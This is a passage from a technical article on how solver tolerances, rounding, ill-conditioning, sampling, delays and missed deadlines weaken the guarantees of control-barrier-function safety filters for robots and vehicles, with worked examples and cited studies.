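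OSQP's *Solver settings* lists defaults of 0.001 for both tolerances and 4,000 for the maximum number of iterations. According to OSQP's R manual, the solver runs its stopping test every 25 iterations, and the test includes the duality gap. For the wall robot, these defaults allow an excess of about 0.0015 m/s.

The tolerances can allow far larger violations if the constraints have different units. Suppose the same filter also limits a motor to 3,000 revolutions per minute, and the motor is running at that limit. The maximum in the formula is then 3,000, so the tolerance is 3.001 for every constraint, including the wall's. An action of 2 m/s exceeds the wall's limit by 1.5 m/s, so it passes the primal test. To prevent this, an engineer can choose units that give all constraints similar magnitudes, or set the relative tolerance to zero.

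Solvers differ in how widely they pool these magnitudes. PIQP takes the maximum over equalities and inequalities together, so a large position in the dynamics can loosen the tolerance on a speed limit. This does little harm because PIQP's default relative tolerance is only $10^{-9}$, according to PREDICT-EPFL's documentation. *ODYN* (2026) describes a robotics solver that tests the two groups separately, although one large inequality can still loosen the tolerance on the others.

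Scaling can also hide an error. Many solvers multiply the rows of a problem by constants to make them similar in size before iterating. If a solver multiplies the wall constraint by 0.01 and then compares the scaled residual with 0.001, the true error can be 0.1 m/s. OSQP offers such a scaled test but leaves it off by default. The solver in *Clarabel* (2024) undoes the scaling before it tests convergence, with a default tolerance of $10^{-8}$. If it stops early, for example at a time limit, it also checks for "near optimality" with a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. A controller that treats both results as success accepts a tolerance 1,000 times looser than the default.

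A tolerance is an upper limit, and some methods end far below it. *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025) reports a linear program that the dual simplex method solved with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ and a largest violation of $5\cdot10^{-18}$. Simplex and active-set methods compute the point where the chosen constraints meet, so the result is accurate almost to the last digit. A first-order method typically stops soon after it meets the tolerance. An engineer who replaces an active-set solver with a splitting solver and keeps the same tolerance may therefore get much larger violations.

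### From a residual to a distance past the wall

Suppose that the solver's actions satisfy the barrier condition only up to an error ε:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h - \varepsilon .$$

The quantity $h + \varepsilon/\gamma$ then satisfies the original condition, since its derivative is also $\dot h$ and the right side equals $-\gamma(h+\varepsilon/\gamma)$. Solving the inequality as before gives

$$h(t) \ge \Big(h(0)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}\Big)e^{-\gamma t} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

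A machine that starts in the safe set may leave it, but $h$ never falls below $-\varepsilon/\gamma$.

For the wall robot, the speed limit becomes $\gamma d + \varepsilon$. Let ε be 0.005 m/s and treat the wall as a line that the robot can cross. With γ = 1 per second, a robot that starts 0.5 m away and moves at the limit crosses the line after 4.6 seconds at 5 mm/s and ends up as much as 5 mm beyond it. With γ = 0.1 per second, it takes 24 seconds to cross but can end up 5 cm beyond. A smaller γ lowers the speed limit before the line, but it also weakens the correction after it. Once the robot has crossed, the exact condition requires it to back away at γ times the overshoot, and the error cancels this requirement completely when the overshoot reaches $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

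The effect is larger when the action controls acceleration instead of speed. Engineers then often apply the barrier construction twice, defining $\psi = \dot h + k_1 h$ and requiring $\dot\psi + k_2\psi \ge 0$. An error of ε in this condition lets ψ fall to $-\varepsilon/k_2$, so $h$ can fall to $-\varepsilon/(k_1k_2)$. An error of 0.005 m/s² can still put $h$ 5 mm below zero when both gains are 1 per second, and half a metre below zero when both are 0.1 per second.

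ε has the same units as $\dot h$, so the same value of ε can correspond to different distances. For a round obstacle of radius $r$, $h$ is often the squared distance from the centre minus $r^2$. In that case, $h = -\varepsilon/\gamma$ corresponds to a point about $\varepsilon/(2r\gamma)$ inside the obstacle. With ε = 0.005 and γ = 1, that is 7 mm for a radius of 0.35 m and 0.5 mm for a radius of 5 m.

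In a predictive filter, if each of the $N$ steps has an error of up to ε in the dynamics constraints, and the model amplifies deviations by at most a factor $L$ per step, the last state can be wrong by

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{N-1}).$$

For 20 steps and $L = 1.1$, this is 57ε, so a tolerance of 1 mm allows an error of almost 6 cm. The tolerance also undermines the shifted plan, because a plan that ends slightly outside the terminal set has no guaranteed continuation.

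An engineer who knows a bound on ε can restore the original guarantee by requiring the solver to satisfy $\dot h \ge -\gamma h + \varepsilon$, a simple case of constraint tightening.

### Input-to-state safety

The bound $-\varepsilon/\gamma$ is an example of input-to-state safety, the property that a bounded error in the action causes only a bounded departure from the safe set. An error $e$ in the action changes $\dot h$ by at most $s(x)\,\|e\|$, where $s(x) = \|\nabla h(x)^\top g(x)\|$ measures how strongly the action affects $h$. If $s$ is 1, as for the wall robot, an action error causes a constraint error of the same size. If $s$ is unbounded, a small action error can cause an arbitrarily large constraint error.

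Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, deal with this by strengthening the barrier condition. In one version they add a linear and a quadratic term:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h + c_1 s(x) + c_2 s(x)^2 .$$

They prove that with an action error of at most $\bar e$, the machine stays in the set

$$h(x) \ge -\frac{\max(0,\ \bar e - c_1)^2}{4\,c_2\,\gamma}.$$

Errors up to $c_1$ therefore do no harm, and larger ones enlarge the set gradually. An older method with only the quadratic term generally guarantees just the enlarged set. Another with only the linear term guarantees the original set for errors up to $c_1$ but guarantees nothing for larger errors.

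Nanayakkara and colleagues addressed actuator and state-estimation errors, but their theorem requires only a bound on the error, so it also covers a solver's error. An engineer can choose $c_1$ and $c_2$ without knowing $\bar e$, and needs $\bar e$ only to calculate the resulting safe set. The stronger condition makes the filter intervene earlier and, under tight actuator limits, may leave no feasible action.

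### Tolerances in two recent layers

Yun and colleagues, whose quadrotor stayed below its ceiling in all 10,000 episodes, set the solver tolerance to 0.0005 for the quadrotor and 0.0001 for a wheeled robot. They capped the solver at 30 iterations. Their table of settings doesn't specify which residual the tolerance bounds. If it bounds the constraint error in metres per second, their gain of 4 per second gives

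$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma} = \frac{0.0005}{4}\ \text{m} = 0.125\ \text{mm}.$$

This is only a rough estimate, because their constraints follow a simulated backup manoeuvre instead of a single barrier function. Still, an error of this size hardly matters for a quadrotor under a 3 m ceiling.

The iteration cap is a greater concern. If the solver reaches it, the residual may exceed the tolerance, and the estimate no longer applies. The settings include no margin for either case. Yun and colleagues suggest margins, but for the error that arises when an approximate simulator supplies the constraints.

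Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, trained controllers for up to 100 quadcopters through a barrier filter that uses operator splitting. They stopped the solver at a tolerance of 0.005, listed without a unit or a norm, or after 5,000 iterations. Their layer rewrites the constraints $Au \le b$ as $Au + s = b$ with slacks $s \ge 0$. A final projection sets negative slacks to zero but leaves the action $u$ unchanged, so it can't remove a violation of $Au \le b$.

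In this method, the tolerance limits the constraint violation if the stopping test covers the slacks as well as the actions. Each iteration produces a new action $u'$ and a slack $s'$ that satisfy $Au' + s' = b$ exactly, and the change in the slack is $s'$ minus a nonnegative number. If the test requires the whole vector of actions and slacks to change by at most 0.005, then $s' \ge -0.005$, so the action violates no constraint by more than 0.005. If the test checks only the action, this argument gives no bound.

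Li and colleagues report that the barrier values stayed above zero in their test runs, and they list no margin in their settings. For a robot that commands its velocity directly, a constraint error of 0.005 would lead to a violation only if it persisted in the unsafe direction while the robot followed the boundary. With γ = 1, the error had to persist this way for 4.6 seconds before the wall robot committed a violation. Short tests in which the filter intervenes only briefly would not reveal the problem.

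### Ill-conditioned problems and undefined outputs

Rounding errors are usually much smaller than these tolerances. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 decimal digits of precision, and a 32-bit number has about seven. But solving a linear system can magnify the errors by a factor of up to roughly the matrix's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. With a condition number of a million, the solution can lose six digits, which leaves about ten in 64-bit arithmetic but only about one in 32-bit.

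A filter's constraints can be ill-conditioned for geometric reasons, for example when two of them are nearly parallel. Interior-point methods add another difficulty, because their matrix contains the ratio of each multiplier to its slack. Near the solution, a constraint that holds with equality may have a multiplier of 1 and a slack of $10^{-8}$, while one that doesn't may have a multiplier of $10^{-8}$ and a slack of 1. The ratios are then $10^8$ and $10^{-8}$. Tightening the tolerance widens this gap and makes the linear systems harder to solve accurately. According to the PIQP documentation, the solver's default tolerances suit 64-bit numbers and can prevent convergence with 32-bit ones.

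As the problems grew, Li and colleagues repeatedly saw infeasibility warnings and solver failures in a baseline that used CvxpyLayer, especially with quadcopters. They then let the baseline violate constraints with a high penalty, which gives up the hard guarantee. This made training possible with five quadcopters but not with 30 or 100. They attribute the failures to ill-conditioned linear systems in the backward pass, which their own method avoids by approximating the gradient.

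Their convergence proof also depends on conditioning, since it assumes that the rows of the constraint matrix are linearly independent. One of their test problems has two control inputs and three obstacles, with one constraint per obstacle. Three rows of two entries can't be linearly independent, so the proof doesn't cover this problem, although training succeeded on it.

At the extreme, the matrix is singular and the solver may divide zero by zero. Floating-point arithmetic then returns NaN ("not a number"). Almost any calculation with a NaN gives another NaN, so one undefined entry can spread to the whole action. Ordinary safety checks may miss it, because every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with a NaN is false. A program that rejects an action if its violation exceeds the tolerance will therefore accept a NaN, but it will reject the NaN if it instead requires the violation to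 be at most the tolerance. For the same reason, a solver that iterates while its residual exceeds the tolerance will stop at a NaN as if it had converged.

In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) showed that when a network computes the constraint matrix of its own optimization layer, some inputs make the matrix singular or nearly singular, and the layer then returns undefined outputs. They demonstrated the failure on an assignment problem, a Sudoku variant and speed planning for an autonomous car. In the driving task, it could occur even without an adversary.

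Their repair limits the condition number to a chosen bound $B$. Before the solver runs, the repair raises every singular value below $\sigma_{\max}/B$ to that level, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. In their tests, with bounds from 2 to 200, this prevented every undefined output and did not make training worse.

The repair makes the problem solvable, but it also changes the constraints. If $A$ is the original matrix, $x'$ the solution of the repaired equations and $x^\star$ a suitable solution of the original ones, Wong and colleagues prove that

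$$\frac{\|x^\star-x'\|}{\|x'\|} \le \frac{\kappa(A)}{B},$$

where $\kappa(A)$ is the condition number of $A$. If $\kappa(A)$ is a million and $B$ is 100, the bound allows an error 10,000 times the size of the solution, which is no useful limit at all. A repaired layer in a safety filter therefore returns a finite action, but the controller still has to check it against the original constraints.

### Verifying an action separately from computing it

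Autenrieb and colleagues build such a check into their exact method for filters with a single barrier constraint. They write this constraint as $a^\top u \ge b$, with bounds $u_{\min,i} \le u_i \le u_{\max,i}$. The largest value of $a^\top u$ that the actuators can produce is

$$M = \sum_i \max(a_i u_{\min,i},\ a_i u_{\max,i}),$$

because each input can contribute its maximum independently of the others. A feasible action exists exactly when $b \le M$. For the wall robot at 0.5 m, the constraint $u \le 0.5$ becomes $-u \ge -0.5$. If the robot can't drive slower than 0.6 m/s, $M$ is −0.6, which is less than −0.5, so the problem is infeasible. The test needs no solver and no tolerance.

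If a feasible action exists, the method searches for a single number, the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ of the barrier constraint. Given λ and the weight $w_i$ of each input in the cost, every input follows from a formula:

$$u_i(\lambda) = \operatorname{clip}\big(u_{\text{net},i} + \lambda a_i/w_i,\ u_{\min,i},\ u_{\max,i}\big).$$

As $\lambda$ grows, $a^\top u(\lambda)$ never decreases. It is linear between breakpoints, which are the values of $\lambda$ where some input leaves or reaches a bound. The algorithm sorts the breakpoints, moves from one to the next, and calculates where $a^\top u(\lambda)$ reaches $b$.

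Suppose a vehicle has two equally weighted brakes that together must provide a deceleration of at least 3 m/s². The first can deliver at most 1 m/s² and the second at most 4 m/s². The network outputs zero for both. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both brakes increase to 1 m/s², where the first reaches its limit. After that only the second increases, and at λ = 2 the brakes reach the exact optimum of 1 and 2 m/s².

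When the network's proposal respects the input bounds, a simpler version also works. It divides the necessary correction among the inputs as if they had no bounds, fixes any input that exceeds a bound at that bound, and divides the remaining correction among the others. For the brakes, the first pass gives 1.5 and 1.5. The first brake is then fixed at 1, and the next pass gives 1 and 2. The method needs at most $n$ passes for $n$ inputs.

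Both algorithms are exact on paper, but a processor rounds their results. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to check whether 0.357 × 1.40 is at least 0.5. The true product is 0.4998, which rounds to 0.500 and wrongly passes. Interval arithmetic avoids this error by rounding the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up, so that the interval always contains the true value. Here the interval runs from 0.499 to 0.500, and since the lower end is below 0.5, the action fails the check.

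Autenrieb and colleagues apply this check to the barrier constraint and to every input bound. If the computed action fails, the controller can try the action that attains $M$, which satisfies the barrier constraint with the largest possible margin. There are three possible outcomes:

- Verified feasible: the lower ends of all intervals show that the action satisfies every constraint.
- Verified infeasible: the upper end of the interval for $M - b$ is negative, so no action can satisfy the constraints.
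- Unresolved: rounding prevents either conclusion, which can happen when $b$ is very close to $M$.

The acceptance check doesn't depend on how the controller obtained the action, so it could also test the output of a general-purpose solver. Checking the output is much easier than proving that the solver converges despite rounding. But the check covers only the numbers stored in the computer, so it can't detect errors in the model or state estimate behind them.

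The benchmark consisted of 2,560 random problems with 4 to 32 inputs, of which 1,920 were feasible. Two thirds of the feasible problems lay at or extremely close to the limit of control authority, where $b = M$. The breakpoint method and MATLAB's active-set solver both solved every feasible problem, and the breakpoint method also recognized all 640 infeasible ones. MATLAB's interior-point solver failed to report success on seven feasible problems, all near the limit, and on five of them it could not compute a search direction. With 32 inputs, the breakpoint method took a median of 0.054 ms, compared with more than 0.5 ms for either MATLAB solver.

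Seven failures in 1,920 is a small share, and the benchmark deliberately favoured difficult problems. But a machine comes close to this limit when it needs almost all of its braking or steering to stay safe, so a solver failure at that point could be dangerous.

The benchmark also shows how small pure rounding errors can be. The worst barrier residual among the breakpoint method's solutions was $-5.63\cdot10^{-12}$. For the wall robot with γ = 1 per second, an error of that size in metres per second would allow an overshoot smaller than an atom, compared with about 1.5 mm for OSQP's default tolerance. However, these residuals came from ordinary floating-point checks, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the interval check would leave a problem unresolved.

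In a simulated aircraft with four control surfaces, the same method enforced an upper limit of 0.24 radians on the angle of attack, while the pilot's reference rose to 0.39. The angle reached 0.412 radians without the filter, but stayed within the limit at every recorded instant with it. All 2,200 problems were feasible, and the filter changed the command in 1,088 of them.

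## What happens when the answer arrives late?

An action can satisfy every constraint when the solver computes it and still be unsafe when the motors apply it, because the machine keeps moving in the meantime. Each command is based on a measurement that is out of date by the time the motors receive it, and the motors hold that command until the next one arrives. If the solver needs longer than the control period, the next command arrives late.

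### The wall robot with late commands

Suppose first that the robot simply holds its command. At distance $d$ from the wall the filter allows a speed of $\gamma d$, and a robot that keeps this speed reaches the wall after

$$\frac{d}{\gamma d} = \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

seconds, whatever the starting distance. With γ = 1 per second, it takes one second from half a metre away and also one second from fifty metres away, because the speed limit at fifty metres is a hundred times higher. If the control period is 0.1 s, the robot can lose nine updates in a row, and the tenth arrives at the moment of contact. With γ = 5 per second, it can lose only one. A larger γ reduces the overshoot $\varepsilon/\gamma$ that a solver error can cause, but it leaves less time to recover from a missed update.

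Now let the solver take one full period, so that every command uses the distance measured one period earlier. Keep γ = 5 per second and a period of 0.1 s. Without the delay, the robot would halve its distance in every period and never touch the wall. With the delay, a robot that starts at rest 0.5 m away moves as follows:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed during the next 0.1 s (m/s) | Distance used to compute that speed (m) |
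|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | none yet |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |

The robot ends up 12.5 cm beyond the wall, although every command was correct for the distance the filter had. Without delay, a robot with control period $T$ stays off the wall as long as $\gamma T \le 1$. A delay of one period lowers this limit to $\gamma T \le 1/4$.

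The faster a vehicle moves, the farther it travels before a late command takes effect. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, or 27 m if the brake command arrives 0.1 s late. If the solver misses its deadline, the old command stays in force for another period, and the next answer may use an older measurement.

### Why a condition at the sampling instants is not enough

The barrier theorem assumes that $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ holds at every moment, but a digital filter enforces it only when it takes a measurement. As soon as the robot moves toward the wall, its speed limit falls below its current speed and the condition fails. The robot still doesn't cross the wall if $\gamma T \le 1$, where $T$ is the time between measurements, but the theorem no longer proves this. With $\gamma = 10$ per second and $T = 0.15$ s, the filter allows 5 m/s at half a metre from the wall, and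 one period later the robot is 25 cm beyond it.

Engineers usually respond by sampling fast. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, work out what this achieves. Let $e$ be the change in the state since the last measurement, $L$ a bound on how quickly the controller's action changes with the state, and λ a bound on how strongly the action affects $\dot h$. Then a controller that satisfies the barrier condition at every measurement satisfies a weaker one in between:

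$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h - L\lambda\|e\| .$$

The last term acts like the solver error ε in the previous section, so $h$ can fall to $-L\lambda\|e\|_{\max}/\gamma$. Faster sampling reduces this violation but doesn't eliminate it. In a simulated cruise control that started on the boundary of the safe set, Bahati and colleagues saw violations regardless of the sampling frequency. They then adjusted the controller to leave a margin for the error, which kept the car in the original safe set even with slow sampling.

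Fast sampling can also fail more badly. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues simulated a filter with a period of 1 ms in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, using a linear model identified from quadrotor data and an elliptical safe set. Along one line through the ellipse, the action has no immediate effect on $h$, so every action satisfies the barrier condition and the filter passes on whatever the controller proposes. Close to the line, the action has so little effect that the filter may need a very large action to satisfy the condition, and the motors then hold that action for a whole period. The proposed action was a constant −0.1, but the filter's output jumped between −3.20 and 2.04, and the state left the safe set.

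One of their remedies pulls the action toward a known safe controller wherever the action has little effect on $h$. Another rotates the safe set so the machine doesn't get stuck near the critical line. In their simulation, the safe controller prevented both the jumps and the violation.

### Deriving a margin for the held command

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, bound the barrier function $h$ itself to keep the system safe between measurements, instead of trying to keep the barrier condition true throughout the period.

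Let $h_k$ and $\dot h_k$ be the values at the measurement time $t_k$, and let τ be the time since then, between 0 and $T$. Choose a number $\eta \ge 0$ such that $\ddot h \ge -\eta$ in every state that the machine can reach within one period, under any action that the actuators can deliver. Integrating once gives

$$\dot h(t_k+\tau) \ \ge\ \dot h_k - \eta\tau,$$

and integrating again gives

$$h(t_k+\tau) \ \ge\ h_k + \dot h_k\,\tau - \tfrac12\eta\tau^2 .$$

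The filter can control $\dot h_k$ through its action. Let it enforce

$$\dot h_k \ \ge\ -\frac{\beta}{T}\,h_k + \tfrac12\eta T, \qquad 0<\beta\le 1 .$$

This is the ordinary barrier condition with $\gamma = \beta/T$ and an added margin of $\tfrac12\eta T$. Substituting it into the bound on $h$ gives

$$h(t_k+\tau) \ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac{\beta\tau}{T}\Big)h_k + \tfrac12\eta\,\tau\,(T-\tau).$$

If $h_k$ is nonnegative, neither term can be negative at any time during the period. The machine is therefore still safe at the next measurement, and the same argument applies to the next period. The new condition is linear in the action, so the filter remains a QP.

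For a robot that approaches a flat wall at constant speed, $\ddot h$ is zero and so is the margin. Only $\beta \le 1$ remains, which is the condition $\gamma T \le 1$ from the wall example. Curved boundaries need a margin. Take a robot that drives at up to 1 m/s inside a round arena with a radius of 1 m, and let $h = 1-\|p\|^2$, where $p$ is its position relative to the centre. While it holds its velocity, $\ddot h$ is at least −2, so η = 2. With β = 1, the filter stops any further approach when

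$$h = \frac{\eta T^2}{2\beta} = T^2 .$$

For a period of 0.1 s, this happens 5 mm from the edge. For 0.01 s, the distance is only 0.05 mm, because it shrinks with the square of the period.

Older methods protect the barrier condition itself, and their margins shrink only in proportion to the period at best. Breeden and colleagues compared them for a wheeled vehicle that had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The table lists how much of the safe set each method gives up, measured in $h$ and with the most favourable gain:

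| Control period (s) | Earlier published margin | Same idea with a tighter bound | Bound on the second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 · 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

The earlier margin contains an exponential function of the period, which makes it useless at a period of 0.1 s. In simulation, the vehicle turned away from its target when using this margin. In another test, only the controllers that used the second-derivative bound got the vehicle through a corridor 0.3 units wide.

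To use the proof, an engineer has to find η, and a loose estimate makes the filter overcautious. The actuators must also be strong enough to provide the margin. If they can satisfy the ordinary barrier condition everywhere with $m$ to spare, a safe action always exists for periods $T$ up to $2m/\eta$, as long as $\gamma T \le \beta$, where γ is the gain in that ordinary condition. The proof also assumes that the new command takes effect at the instant of the measurement, which leaves no time to solve the QP.

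### Checking the predicted end of the period

A filter can instead predict the state at the next measurement and require $h$ to be large enough there. This alone still allows unsafe motion between measurements. For example, a robot that drives at 2 m/s and takes a measurement every 0.1 s moves 0.2 m between measurements. It can touch the surface of a pillar with a radius of 0.35 m at two successive measurements and pass 1.5 cm deep through the pillar between them.

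Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, close this gap with a buffer δ. In its simplest version, their condition is

$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ \ge\ -\beta\,h(x_k) + \delta, \qquad 0<\beta\le1,$$

where $x_{k+1}$ is the predicted state at the next measurement. Suppose that the gradient of $h$ never exceeds $G$ and that the state changes at a rate of at most $M$. Then $h$ can change by at most $GMT$ within one period. If the period ends with $h \ge \delta$ and δ is at least $GMT$, then $h$ cannot have been negative at any time during it.

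This bound is simple but conservative. For the pillar, where $h$ is the distance from its surface, it gives a 20 cm buffer to prevent a 1.5 cm violation. A robot touching the pillar would have to drive directly away at full speed to satisfy the condition. The buffer also shrinks only in proportion to the period. The margin of Breeden and colleagues, by contrast, would be zero here, because the second derivative of the distance is never negative when the robot drives straight past a round pillar.

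Predicting $h$ at the end of the period also handles constraints that the ordinary barrier condition can't. If the action is an acceleration, it doesn't appear in the first derivative of the distance, but it does change the distance by the end of the period. The same condition covers limits that depend directly on the action, such as the torque limits that prevent a robot from tipping over. However, some action must satisfy the condition in every state where the filter relies on it, and no such action exists for a car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall one metre away. The predicted $h$ is also generally nonlinear in the action, so the filter has to linearize the prediction or give up the QP.

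### Correcting for a known delay

When the controller knows the delay, it can predict the machine's state when the new command takes effect. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, assume a delay of exactly $n$ control periods. The controller stores the last $n$ commands, which have been sent but have not yet taken effect. It simulates the model under those commands, starting from the measured state, and applies the barrier condition to the resulting state. The constraint stays linear in the action. The new command then replaces the oldest stored one.

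For the wall robot with one period of delay, the prediction is

$$\hat d_{k+1} = d_k - T\,u_{k-1},$$

and the filter limits the new speed to $\gamma\hat d_{k+1}$. With γ = 5 per second and a period of 0.1 s, the commands are now 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 m/s. The robot halves its distance in every period, just as it would without the delay, except that it starts one period later.

The guarantee requires an accurate model and a machine that stays safe until the first command takes effect. The controller also can't react to anything new during the delay. If the prediction error is small and bounded, a barrier condition with a matching margin still works. For the car at 20 m/s, a 5% error in the predicted speed causes a position error of 10 cm after 0.1 s, compared with 2 m if the controller ignores the delay.

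Singletary and colleagues simulated a Segway that had to balance within 0.5 m of its starting point. Without a margin, it stayed in the safe set when the controller ran at 40 Hz but left it at 20 Hz or with a 30 ms delay. It remained safe when the controller included margins for noise in the state estimate and for holding each command until the next update.

Solver times vary from one period to the next, but the controller can still satisfy the assumption of a fixed delay by holding every answer until the end of the period. It then reacts somewhat more slowly on easy problems, but it can predict exactly when each command will act. This works only if the solver always finishes within the period.

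### What schedulers do with a missed deadline

A solver can miss its deadline even on an easy problem, because it usually shares the processor with other programs. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) describes two policies for this case. Under "Kill", the scheduler terminates the late computation and starts a new one with a fresh measurement. Under "Skip-Next", it lets the late computation run into the next period and starts no new one until that period ends. Until a new command arrives, the actuators either hold the last command or receive zero.

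Suppose the wall robot's solver takes 0.12 s and the period is 0.1 s. Kill discards every attempt, so the robot never receives a new command unless the problem becomes easier to solve. Skip-Next delivers an answer every 0.2 s, each based on a measurement that is 0.2 s old. This amounts to a one-period delay with a period of 0.2 s, so the robot stays off the wall only if γ is at most 1.25 per second.

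A command of zero is safe for a robot whose commands set its speed, because the robot stops. For a car whose commands set its acceleration, zero means coasting toward the obstacle, while repeating the last command would at least continue any braking already under way. Neither choice is safe for every machine, and finding a safe substitute is a separate problem.

Engineers need a limit on how often a controller misses deadlines before they can prove anything about it. A common limit allows at most $m$ misses in any $k$ consecutive periods. For a linear system with a linear controller, Vreman and colleagues use one matrix for a period in which the controller meets its deadline, one for a miss and, under Skip-Next, one for a late completion. They bound how fast any permitted sequence of these matrices can make the state grow. If the growth rate is below one, the machine settles at its resting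 point under every permitted pattern of misses.

This result establishes stability, which doesn't rule out a collision. A robot can overshoot a wall by 10 cm before settling in front of it. The linear analysis also doesn't directly apply to a safety filter, which behaves nonlinearly because it switches between accepting and changing the proposal.

For safety, the longest run of misses matters most. A limit of $m$ misses in $k$ periods allows at most $m$ in a row, so a command stays in force for at most $(m+1)T$. The derivation by Breeden and colleagues shows that $h$ stays nonnegative throughout the assumed period, so the next command can safely arrive sooner. An engineer can therefore replace $T$ with $(m+1)T$, again leaving aside the computing delay. For the wall robot, the condition becomes $(m+1)\gamma T \le 1$. In the round arena, allowing three misses in a row raises the longest hold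 from 0.1 to 0.4 s and the distance from the edge from 5 mm to 8.3 cm.

The scheduler has to guarantee the limit on consecutive misses, because a low miss rate in tests doesn't guarantee it. At 200 Hz, a controller runs 720,000 periods per hour. If each period independently has a 1% chance of a miss, three misses in a row occur about 0.7 times per hour. Real misses probably cluster more, because the problem changes little from one period to the next and a hard problem tends to stay hard.

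Some schedulers avoid misses by adjusting the control periods. Domenighini, Pazzaglia and colleagues, in *Resource-Aware Rate-Adaptive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions and Real-Time Guarantees*, simulated three robots that share one processor. Each robot's controller chooses its next period together with its next action, using the condition

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge h(x_k)\,e^{-\gamma T_k},$$

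where $T_k$ is the chosen period. Far from obstacles, a robot can choose a long period and leave the processor to the others. Before each choice, an algorithm computes the shortest period that still lets every task finish on time, and each command takes effect only when the next period begins.

Assuming each robot's computation takes at most 0.05 s, the shortest period that is always available is 0.15 s. If several robots approach obstacles together, this period may be too long for any action to satisfy the condition, and the suggested remedy is to relax the safety constraint with a penalty. The condition covers only the sampling instants, so small violations remain possible between them. The schedule also depends on the 0.05 s bound, but the simulations used IPOPT, a general nonlinear solver with no guaranteed running time.

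### Why the mean latency is the wrong figure

A controller has to meet its deadline in the slowest period as well as in a typical one, and the mean says little about the slowest. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, compared their filter with robust MPC, which plans for worst-case disturbances. Their filter uses a trained network to propose the plan, so the online problem is convex and easier to solve. They timed the methods on a simulated pendulum, from a grid of 40 by 60 starting states. They also timed a version of robust MPC that only checks whether a feasible plan exists:

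| Method | Mean (s) | Maximum (s) | Maximum in control periods of 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPC | 5.20 | 42.17 | 843 |
| Feasibility check for robust MPC | 4.37 | 6.77 | 135 |
| Proposed filter | 0.14 | 0.26 | 5 |

Robust MPC and its feasibility check have similar mean solve times, but the maximum for robust MPC is six times higher. The solver took longest from starting states where no safe plan exists, because it was slow to detect that the problem was infeasible. A controller most urgently needs a quick answer in these states, and a test that samples only states with safe plans would not reveal the delay.

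The proposed filter is 36 times faster on average and far more predictable. But its mean solving time is almost three times the control period of 0.05 s, so it could not have controlled the pendulum in real time on the computer used for the comparison. The longest solve in the test took 0.26 s, but another state might take longer, and ruling that out requires a proof of the worst-case solving time.

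Reports on recent robots can also omit how often the computation misses its deadline. In *SafeMind*, Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026) ran a barrier filter on two four-legged robots at 200 Hz, which leaves 5 ms per cycle. They report that the whole computation took an average of 2.08 ms on the robot's own computer, including 1.30 ms for the QP and 0.31 ms for estimating uncertainty. This is less than half of the available time, but their breakdown by component contains only averages, so it doesn't show how often a cycle exceeded 5 ms. They cap the solver at 20 iterations, which limits the solving time but may stop the solver before it converges.

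Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the robot violated a safety limit when the system ran more slowly. Violations occurred in 0.58% of time steps under normal conditions, 1.12% with 20 ms of additional perception latency, 1.84% with the control rate lowered to 100 Hz, and 3.02% at 50 Hz. These tests slowed every cycle by a fixed amount, so they don't show what happens when a single solve takes far longer than usual.

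Wabersich and colleagues, by contrast, report the longest evaluation time for the explicit formula on the Bosch motor. An engineer can compare that time directly with the control period.

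## How much does warm-starting help?

A warm start begins the solver at a guess, usually the previous solution, while a cold start uses a fixed default point, such as zero. Most controllers warm-start their solvers because consecutive problems differ little. If the wall robot with γ = 1 per second drives at its limit of 0.5 m/s for 0.1 s, its distance to the wall falls from 0.5 to 0.45 m, and the limit falls to 0.45 m/s. The previous solution is then off by 0.05 m/s, while a start from zero is off by 0.45 m/s.

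### What each kind of solver can reuse

A warm-started active-set method reuses the previous solve's list of constraints that hold with equality. In the corner example, the dual solver needed two iterations to reach (0.5, 0.3) m/s, one for each wall. A period later the limits are 0.45 and 0.27 m/s. Both walls are already on the list, so the solver finds the new answer by solving a single linear system. A primal method needs a feasible start, but the old action now exceeds both limits, so the method must first recompute the point where the listed constraints meet.

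Warm-starting a splitting solver requires the old multipliers as well as the old action. In the one-wall example with a proposal of 2 m/s, the multiplier at the solution was 1.5. Starting from both values, the solver returns 0.5 m/s after one iteration and exactly 0.45 m/s after two. It converges this quickly only because the penalty weight is 1. If the program keeps the action but resets the multiplier to zero, the first iteration returns 1.25 m/s, which is worse than the 1 m/s from a cold start.

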